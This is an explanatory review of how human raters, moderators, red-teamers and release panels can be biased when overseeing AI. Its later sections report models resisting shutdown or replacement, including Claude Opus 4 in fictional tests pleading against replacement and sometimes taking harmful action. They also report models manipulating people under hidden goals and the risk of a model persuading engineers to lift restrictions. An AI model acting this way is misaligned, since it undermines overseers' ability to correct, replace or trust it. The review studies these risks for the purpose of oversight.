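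Ibrahim and colleagues had already partly answered this objection. In a 2025 version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they also trained two models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, and they later added a third model. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. If the conversations themselves made models less reliable, the cold models should have become less reliable too.

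However, cold replies aren't neutral, because practice at being direct and concise may help a model with factual questions and so hide some of the harm the conversations cause. Shi and colleagues also trained smaller models than those in the cold control, on about ten times as many conversations. Training the larger models on the original replies would separate the two explanations better than either team's control does.

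Some of Shi and colleagues' own results are evidence against making every reply warm. In another experiment, they trained the same models on material closer to the test subjects, and uniform warmth lowered all three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 percentage points. These scores measure whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it otherwise states. Adapting the tone to the subject gave each model a better honesty score than uniform warmth did. In a preliminary experiment closer to RLHF, they rewarded a model for empathy. Its empathy improved but its factual recall and honesty got worse, although this was one run on one model.

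Warmth probably does make a model less accurate when applied indiscriminately, but the size of the effect is uncertain and it doesn't seem inevitable. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts produced the best trivia score of the eight sets of instructions they tried. Raters could make the same distinction, since rewarding a kind reply to a bereaved user trains the reward model differently from rewarding a kind reply to a question about doses.

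### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that bias could come from the rater's mood, attention and strain while labelling, as well as from the answer itself. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without reservation and put off practical advice. Unlike a preference for sycophancy, this preference wouldn't depend on whether the answer agrees with the user's beliefs.

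Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain on raters could affect preference labels, but they say they have no direct evidence of this. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They argue that it could extend to preference labelling because the same people may do both kinds of work, or because some of the prompts that raters see are distressing.

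Their calculation shows why a modest effect could matter. Suppose raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. A validating answer that would have won 50% of comparisons then gains 0.2 × 15 = 3 points and wins 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 53% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 0.12. With a λ of 0.1, as in the table above, the chatbot would give that answer about 77% of the time instead of 50%.

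Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also be strained at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters provide only as much statistical information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't increase the average shift but makes it harder to measure, and raters who are all strained can look reliable because they agree with one another. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among raters of chatbot answers.

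The weakest part of the proposal is the direction of the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk infer it partly from attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. Research on mood suggests other possibilities, including that a gloomy rater pays more attention to detail. A low mood that makes every answer look worse by the same amount may not bias comparisons, because the difference between the answers stays the same. Strain has to change what the rater values, not just how harshly they judge, to affect the reward as the proposal describes.

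The hypothesis would gain support if a rater's preference for validating answers grew as the rater saw more distressing material. An unusually comforting chatbot would be weaker evidence, since its developer may have wanted it that way. Outsiders can rarely check for such a shift because it requires records of individual raters' work. If preferences stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines, the hypothesis would be much less plausible.

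### Labels without a settled preference

All of these accounts assume that raters already have a preference, which their feelings then distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record such a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and that they often make up a preference on the spot from whatever stands out to them.

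In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the first case as showing that the rater had no preference. They suggest that the second rater may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Emotional content is likely to matter most in cases like the second, because a touching detail can determine which consideration comes to mind.

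In PRISM, the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for reworded prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. These raters scored items one at a time. Choosing between two answers may be easier, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

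In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts could still be wrong, because consistent raters could be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

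Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. Raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation, so a developer couldn't have screened out the inconsistent raters in advance. This is consistent with a cause that changes from hour to hour, such as the rater's state, but also with ordinary lapses of concentration.

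A consistent rater can still interpret the question differently from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Someone who always reads it the second way will add the same 0.8 for warmth every time and pass every test of consistency. A developer who removed only the inconsistent raters would keep that person, whose labels would then make up a larger share of the training data.

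## Red-teaming and moderating distressing material

The evidence of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderators, who decide whether posts, images and videos may stay online. Moderators and red-teamers handle upsetting material for weeks or years, whereas most participants in the experiments described so far saw a single case or message. Long exposure might change a reviewer in four ways, each leading to different errors. In this table, flagging an item means marking it as breaking a rule.

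| What changes | Likely error | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Distress: the reviewer becomes anxious, low or exhausted | Unclear | Moderators' health, not their verdicts |
| Numbing: the material arouses less feeling | Rating harm as milder than it is | Moral judgements of ordinary adults over 15 days |
| Drift: the line between acceptable and unacceptable moves | Flagging too many borderline items, or too few | Judgements in laboratory tasks |
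| Belief: a false claim seems truer after repetition | Passing false claims | Moderators' verdicts within one session |

### Distress

Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift (Spence and DeMarco, 2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*). In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, the Philippines, Colombia and Mexico. The moderators spent about three hours a day on distressing material and reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of it in the past two weeks. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

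The questionnaires may overstate how many moderators are ill. In a second sample, 5 of 19 American moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The interviewers did find more severe PTSD symptoms in these moderators than in 26 data labellers and technical support workers, who don't expect to see upsetting material. Many AI raters have jobs more like those of the labellers and support workers.

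A manager can't judge strain from hours alone. In the international sample, avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on dealing with a problem, predicted how severe a moderator's symptoms were, while daily hours of distressing material did not. But in *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and red-teamers and found that those with more weekly exposure slept worse.

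It is also unclear whether distress builds up over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employs the researchers. Secondary traumatic stress, or trauma symptoms from other people's suffering, averaged 21.1 on a scale from 10 to 50 in the first three months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout got slightly worse. All the moderators were offered a resilience programme, and there was no comparison group.

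Only 131 of them completed the third survey. Their stress score had started lower, at 20.2, so it rose by one point even though the overall average stayed flat, but the rise was not statistically significant. Some of the rest may have quit, and others had joined too late for a third survey. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) concludes that moderators' stress and fatigue seem to accumulate with length of service. Both findings could be right if most of the damage comes after the first year or so.

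None of these studies compared moderators' decisions with correct answers, so it is an assumption that distress makes those decisions worse, and the direction of any errors is uncertain. One of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" their judgement, while another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Hardened moderators might pass too much, and hypersensitive ones might flag too much. Many distressed moderators may also judge as well as anyone else, despite suffering greatly.

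### Numbing

*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) measured how numbing affects judgements. For 15 days, the researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some headlines arrived once and others as often as every day. On day 16, participants rated how unethical each act was on a 100-point scale. Acts they had already read about averaged 79.4, compared with 80.9 for new ones. More repetition generally led to more lenient ratings, apparently because people felt less angry.

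A difference of 1.5 points would change few verdicts, but the experiment measured numbing only to particular headlines. By day 16, participants had received 75 texts about corporate wrongdoing. If these had dulled their reaction to wrongdoing in general, their ratings of new and repeated headlines would have fallen together, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. General numbing would be more worrying for moderators, who mostly see new examples of familiar kinds of harm. *HateBuffer* (2025), a test of software that softens hate speech for moderators, did not measure numbing directly either.

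Numbing can also protect the worker. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that emotional distance develops naturally as moderators adapt to the job. Whether it harms their verdicts probably depends on what they are judging. A moderator who feels nothing can check whether an image shows a banned weapon almost as well, but may be worse at rating the cruelty of a message, because an emotional reaction is some of the evidence.

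### Drift

A reviewer's standard can shift even if their feelings stay the same. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical requests became rare, people began to object to harmless ones.

Red-team reviewers could likewise start flagging more borderline outputs as developers fix a model and clearly harmful outputs become rarer. Suppose that in the first week, 100 of every 1,000 outputs are clearly harmful and another 100 are borderline. Reviewers flag all the harmful ones and 20 of the borderline ones, for a total of 120. By the eighth week, only 40 are clearly harmful, but reviewers flag all of those and 80 of the 100 borderline ones. The total is still 120, so the model appears not to have improved.

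However, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a large body of research, mostly on searching for objects in images, has found the opposite. When targets are rare, people miss more of them because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Which effect occurs seems to depend critically on whether people get feedback on their answers. These experiments did not test moderators, so a manager should be prepared for drift in either direction.

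### Belief in repeated falsehoods

People tend to find a claim more believable if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The effect doesn't require emotion, but moderators may be especially exposed to it because they see the same falsehoods repeatedly. Some former moderators told The Verge, a technology news site, that the material had gradually made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust.

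Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their shifts. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After some unrelated questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Half the headlines in each set were false. Moderators judged 45.3% of the new headlines to be true, compared with 48.5% of the repeated ones. (The paper's figure of 7.1% is the relative increase.)

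Repetition raised ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made moderators more lenient without clearly making them worse at telling the two apart. The effect was also fairly small, at 0.10 points on a six-point scale, compared with a 0.66-point difference between true and false headlines.

The researchers found similar effects on false headlines among 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, then ran a second experiment with 239 moderators. Moderators who had first rated how interesting the headlines were again found repeated false ones more accurate, but those who had first rated accuracy did not. A moderator who checks facts may therefore be fairly safe. The risk may be greater for someone who reads false claims while judging something else, such as a rater who scores the tone of 40 chatbot answers that repeat the same myth about vaccines.

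Knowing that some of the material is false may not do much to stop repeated claims from seeming truer to reviewers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) found that repetition made claims seem truer by 0.34 standard deviations when researchers warned people that some were false before they first saw them, and by 0.44 when they didn't. The difference was not significant.

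Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect could make moderators less accurate over time, but they repeated each headline only once, within a single session. Pillai and colleagues found that repeated headlines also seemed truer at the end of a 15-day study, but their participants weren't moderators. The case for a long-term decline in moderators' accuracy depends on combining the two results.

### A red-teaming session

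Red-teamers face the same pressures, but they also help create the material. Pendse and colleagues use the term "interactional labor" for this work, in which the tester plays a malicious person, imagines what harm could follow, documents what the model does and then starts again. They argue that taking part is harder on people than watching. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as evidence that pretence can still be stressful. Participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real, and they showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text.

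In an invented session, a tester called Ines spends an hour with a companion chatbot. For the first half, she plays a woman whose boyfriend reads all her messages, borrowing details from a friend's life. The chatbot tells her that many couples share passwords. Ines then plays the boyfriend and asks, with growing anger, how to find his girlfriend. The chatbot advises him to talk to her, but mentions that some phone plans show where each phone is. At the end of the hour, Ines labels each reply by how harmful it was.

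After half an hour playing the frightened woman, Ines may take the remark about passwords as a betrayal and label it more severely than someone who had only read the transcript. The reply to the boyfriend may seem mild beside the threats she has just written for him, or she may excuse it because she pushed so hard to get it. She may also want to count the reply as a success because she has been trying to make the chatbot fail. She does the labelling last, when she is most tired.

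The best evidence on such sessions comes from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who often face prejudice about their education. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice, then judged whether it had. The participants made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. The most common method, used in 37 attempts, was to have the chatbot play a prejudiced character.

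Participants' distress rose sharply during the session (d = 1.08), and five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant described feeling both hurt by the replies and proud of having produced them. The study had no comparison group doing other demanding work, so effort or frustration may have caused some of the increase.

The interviews suggest how such feelings could affect the labels. Many participants judged replies more harmful when the tone was realistic and humanlike. When the chatbot supported a stereotype with statistics, they found it hard to separate their feelings from the criteria, and some made themselves label the reply safe even though it upset them. One felt "overpowered by logic". These participants may have overcorrected, since a true statistic can still support an unfair conclusion. The ambiguous cases included harmful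 replies that participants thought they had prompted too directly.

It isn't clear that any of these labels were wrong. The researchers relied on participants' own judgements of harm, and a lifelike insult may hurt users more than a stilted one. Participants also used their unease to decide what to ask next, which seems to have helped them find faults. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. The group members may have noticed more, or they may have been reacting to their own hurt. A manager could learn more by asking members of the group who didn't take part in the sessions to label the transcripts.

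### Red-teamers' working conditions

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red-teamers' wellbeing, and only nine of the 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey were red-teamers. These nine worked with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, usually in stretches of about an hour and a half, while most people in the full survey did so for 30 to 40 hours. All nine had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five had used it. The interviews suggested that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves.

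Pendse and colleagues add that many red-teamers work on contracts without health benefits, and that confidentiality agreements can make it risky to discuss the work. But red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, and 14 of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants wanted a longer session. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that testers felt more distance from the material when they wrote for a third-person character than when they wrote as themselves, but did not test whether this distance protects them.

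The feelings of the people in charge can also change what a red team finds. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. One worked for an outsourcing firm and had been generating fake news about weather disasters. Managers at first thought the results might be useful for social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop because they wanted the blue team, which defends the system, to win. Another interviewee's group could discuss only its assigned keywords. A red team may therefore report few failures only because someone stopped it from looking.

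### Warning signs

Managers can spot some problems in reviewers' work without waiting for them to report distress. The most useful sign is a change in how often reviewers flag control items, which have known correct verdicts and are mixed into the normal queue. If reviewers flag fewer harmful and fewer harmless controls, they have become more lenient. If they flag fewer harmful controls but more harmless ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

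Showing reviewers the same control items again can mislead, since repetition alone may make a claim seem truer or an act less wrong. It is safer to split a pool of similar items at random, use one half early and the other later, and give both halves to new reviewers for comparison. Each half needs to be large, because a fall in the flag rate from 60% to 45% could easily be chance with 20 items per half but would be about twice the standard error with 100.

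Shorter reading times are harder to interpret. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a 600-word transcript can't have read it all, since most people would need more than two minutes. But experienced reviewers may be faster because they know where to look, so a drop in reading time is more worrying if accuracy on the controls falls too.

Long runs of the same label may mean that a reviewer has stopped thinking about each item. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people who labelled the sentiment of texts, a task that need not be distressing. Their average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, though the trend was weak for one of them. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where their agreement fell most steeply.

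A change in the material can also lengthen runs of the same label. If three labels are equally common and occur in random order, the average run is 1.5 items. If one label rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average is 1.8, even if the reviewer considers every item carefully. A manager can allow for this by shuffling the reviewer's labels many times and checking whether runs in the original order are longer on average than runs in the shuffled ones.

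Reviewers may also start avoiding a category of material by skipping it, passing it to colleagues or marking everything in it as ambiguous. This isn't necessarily misconduct, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists opting out among the ways to protect red-teamers. But if everyone who finds child abuse material unbearable opts out, all the decisions about it will fall to a few people, who may be unusually numb or may just cope well. Managers should let people opt out without penalty and check the remaining reviewers' accuracy on that category separately.

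## Overseeing models that persuade or attract sympathy

Reviewers who judge a persuasive model may be persuaded by it themselves, whereas moderators and red-teamers mostly struggle with material that upsets them. Suppose a reviewer, Tomas, has to decide whether a chatbot argued fairly when a user asked about rent controls. Halfway through the transcript, he starts to agree with the chatbot. Its omissions then look to him like sensible focus, and he passes the transcript. The argument may well have been fair, but Tomas is now a poor judge of that, because an unfair argument that convinced him would have looked the same.

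Persuasion is riskier when a model argues about its own restrictions. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes influence over people as a weak link in other risks, including loss of control over AI. A system could get around a restriction by persuading an engineer to lift it. Reviewers may also feel sorry for a system, even if its arguments are weak.

### Facts and stories

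Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one was "Be as persuasive as you can", and others told the model to tell stories, reframe the issue in moral terms, or supply plenty of facts and evidence.

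The models moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points with the basic instruction and by 10.6 points with the instruction to supply information, compared with a group who had no persuasive conversation. No other instruction, including storytelling, did as well as supplying information. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by about 1.4 points, and moral reframing did worse than it.

The models seemed to persuade people by making many claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence from comparing instructions, because the researchers didn't directly vary the number of claims. A model that makes more claims may also write more or sound more expert.

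The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation therefore rose from about two to nine or ten. These inaccuracies may not be why the model was more persuasive. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

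These results weaken the view that emotion is the main danger. A reviewer watching for sad stories could approve the most persuasive conversations in these experiments because they read like briefings. But the results don't show that emotion is harmless, since the researchers compared instructions, not amounts of emotion, and a list of facts about hospital deaths can also frighten people. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had instructions to stay respectful, neutral and calm, so a reviewer who relied on tone would have found little to object to.

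When a model persuades with factual claims, a reviewer can at least check them. If 62% of a transcript's claims are accurate, a reviewer who checks three at random has about a 76% chance of finding at least one inaccurate claim (1 − 0.62³). The story of the grieving daughter contains much less that a reviewer can check.

Taking part in a conversation may be riskier than reading one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A red-teamer who spends an afternoon arguing with a model could therefore still favor its position when the release panel meets. Someone who reads the transcript might be less affected, but the experiments did not test that.

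### Why an opinion differs from a verdict

Participants in these experiments reported their opinion of a policy, whereas a reviewer has to apply a criterion. Someone who changes their mind after learning an accurate fact about rent controls has made no error. Tomas could come to favour rent controls and still fail the transcript because two of its figures are wrong. The experiments did not measure whether participants noticed wrong figures, so they can't show how often a persuaded reviewer would pass a faulty argument.

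A shift of 10.6 points is an average movement along a scale, so it doesn't mean that 10.6% of reviewers would change a fail to a pass. The average could come from many people moving slightly or a few moving a long way. Participants were also ordinary volunteers, while reviewers usually know that they are testing a model and may read more suspiciously.

However, the models are now old, with the newest dating from early 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing would add about 1.6 points of persuasion. Changes in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive one made accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points less often.

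Some review decisions resemble political opinions more than others. A reviewer can look up the safe dose of paracetamol and ignore how convincing the chatbot was. The decision to release a model depends on values and predictions, much as an opinion on rent controls does, so the reviewer can't look up the answer. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to fact-checking but perhaps a reasonable warning for release panels, especially if members have been discussing the decision with the model itself.

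### Persuasion in ordinary conversations

Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody asks them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models using simulated users who wanted information or advice. All but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. Appeals to logic were the most common, appearing in 69% of replies.

This is less alarming than it sounds. Any advice that comes with a reason can count as an appeal to logic, and we want chatbots to give reasons. The users were language models, so the audit couldn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Poungpeth and colleagues also warn that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive.

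Replies about mental health offered encouragement 53% of the time, compared with about 20% across all topics, and also contained more affirmation and appeals to positive feelings. Much of this is ordinary kindness, but a team that tests a model only on politics and marketing would see little of its emotional language and would miss it in the conversations where users are likely to be most vulnerable.

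The audit also compared the models' replies with 372 popular Reddit comments on the same topics. Of those comments, 63% used a persuasive technique, and only 23% appealed to logic. The commenters relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. A reviewer who has learned to spot manipulation from human examples may therefore look for the wrong signs in a model's replies. One better sign may be that a reply doesn't encourage the user to reflect. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged reflection fell from about 21% to under 4%.

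### Why influence is hard to exert reliably

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to sceptics who doubt that a model could reliably persuade any particular person. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Google DeepMind gave its Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund, and in one condition also told it to use manipulative tactics. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

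In the political conversations, 30.3% of replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had told the model to use them and 8.8% when they had not. Yet people who talked to the model with those instructions were often no more likely to change their beliefs or act on them. Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where, without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did.

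People's beliefs changed less in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged another group of people. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, since a model may turn to guilt only when it is already failing to persuade. They suggest that counting emotional tactics is a poor way to measure influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found a similar problem with automated manipulation detectors, whose results did not track how far people's beliefs had shifted.

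Reviewers who know what to look for may resist manipulation better than sceptics suggest. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Their beliefs moved towards the model's aim, but 78% less when the screen showed labels naming the model's tactics and motives. However, every participant talked to a manipulative model, so the labels may have made people either better at recognising manipulation or simply more suspicious of any advice.

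Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people may choose to sit through long, fact-filled political conversations outside an experiment. This protects the public more than it protects reviewers, whose job is to read the whole conversation.

A model that rarely sways reviewers can also succeed if it needs only one person's approval. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of swaying any given reviewer. If it can approach 20 reviewers separately and needs only one to agree, its chance of success is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it needs three members of a five-person panel to agree, its chance is about 0.1%. The second figure holds only if the reviewers decide independently, which they may not do if they all read the same persuasive memo.

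### Models that seek a relationship

A model can also influence people by being good company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in the user's life. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal activity of one model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

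People rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones on 100-point scales, but only 0.2 points more helpful, which is well within the margin of error. So participants could like a model more without thinking it more helpful, which is reassuring for reviewers who judge by a specific criterion. But the ratings were not checked against correct answers, so we can't tell whether participants overlooked a likeable model's mistakes.

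The warmer versions' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth, partly because people got used to them and partly because people came to like the colder versions more. Raters who judge single exchanges see a warm model when it is most appealing, so their labels may overstate how much users will like it after a month.

The results for attachment were different. People who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder than other participants when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month even as the conversations became less enjoyable. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to their model, although it took extra time. Some of them were probably being polite. People in a separate group who had talked to a model only once were about half as likely to say goodbye, but the researchers did not randomly assign people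 to the two groups.

The result most relevant to a shutdown decision is that, after a month, people who had used the warmer versions scored 4.9 points higher on a measure of belief that AI really is conscious, though most participants still thought it wasn't. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had changed only how the model behaved towards people. Unless this also made AI in general more conscious, the belief shifted for reasons unrelated to whether it was true. A red-teamer who has spent weeks with a friendly model may therefore be more inclined than a colleague who has read only the summary to believe that the panel would be switching off something conscious.

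Some companion chatbots respond to a user's goodbye with emotional pressure, such as begging them not to leave. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), people stayed longer when chatbots did this, but some also felt angry, guilty or creeped out. The same appeal might therefore make one reviewer more lenient and another harsher.

### Switching off a robot that objects

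Researchers began testing people's sympathy for machines long before chatbots could plead convincingly. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues asked 85 people, nearly all students, to spend about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half the participants not to and said it was scared.

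Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with one of the other 42. People who switched off the pleading robot also hesitated longer, ten seconds on average compared with 4.7 for those who heard no plea.

Sympathy explains only some of this. Several people said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of pressing the wrong thing, or said they had been given a choice. They also lost nothing by leaving the robot on. A panel deciding whether to switch off a dangerous model has a strong reason to act, so 13 out of 43 is not an estimate of how many panel members would give in.

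Horstmann and colleagues found that a robot's friendliness had no detectable effect on whether people switched it off, although they had expected a friendly robot to be harder to switch off. People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded to stay on, averaging 14 seconds compared with six when a friendly robot pleaded. The researchers suggest that the plea clashed with people's earlier impression of the businesslike robot. But hesitation times varied so much in that group that a few very slow people could have raised the average.

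A firm instruction seems to make a large difference. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a 2007 experiment by robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck, in which a cat-like robot begged for its life while a scientist made participants turn it off. All of them eventually did. Horstmann and colleagues report that participants took three times as long to turn the robot off if it had earlier been intelligent and agreeable. In another of Bartneck's experiments, everyone followed instructions to give a robot the strongest electric shock available, although they felt uncomfortable and showed it compassion.

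Sympathy may therefore delay people who have clear orders to switch a robot off, and stop some of those who are free to choose. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different robots and tasks. Obedience also has a drawback in a reviewer, since someone who would switch off any system when told to might just as readily approve one when told to.

People can react this way even to a machine that doesn't plead or have a face. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, and then asked them to turn it off. They varied only how the arm moved as it shut down. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do in such robots, and most of these students described the arm as having died. For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and most said that it had gone to sleep.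 This second group also rated the arm as more likeable and more intelligent.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had become convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Lemoine had been testing whether it used discriminatory or hateful speech. He published an edited interview in which the chatbot's answers expressed a fear of being turned off, which they compared to death. Google said its reviewers had found that the evidence did not support his claim. It put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

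Lemoine was reviewing LaMDA for hateful speech when he concluded that it was sentient. Going beyond his criterion wasn't an error in itself, because people who test for one problem should report others they find, but his evidence was weak. One of his questions assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A model trained to continue conversations plausibly is likely to accept such a premise, and might have agreed just as readily if he had suggested that it felt nothing. He could have tested this better by asking each question in a fresh conversation and comparing the answers.

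Lemoine both held the conversations and judged them, and Google's reviewers were less convinced that the model was sentient. They may have judged more clearly because they were not part of the conversations, or they may have favored the answer that suited Google, which would face awkward questions about a sentient product. The case shows that a professional tester can come to believe a model is sentient, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

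### Appeals against replacement

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes tests using fictional scenarios in which its model Claude Opus 4 learned that it might be taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means. These included emailing pleas to decision-makers, according to the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks). When the scenario left it no other option, it sometimes took harmful action.

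A model facing retirement does not always plead to be kept. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, the model was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models.

Some of those users pass on a model's appeals. In *A letter to Kyle Fish on the retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a user writes to an AI welfare researcher at Anthropic about the model's persistent appeals to continue existing, and calls the Claude 3 models "deeply kind". The user says the model offered to describe its inner experience after learning that a letter was possible. The description is harder to interpret because the model produced it for a reader who might affect its future.

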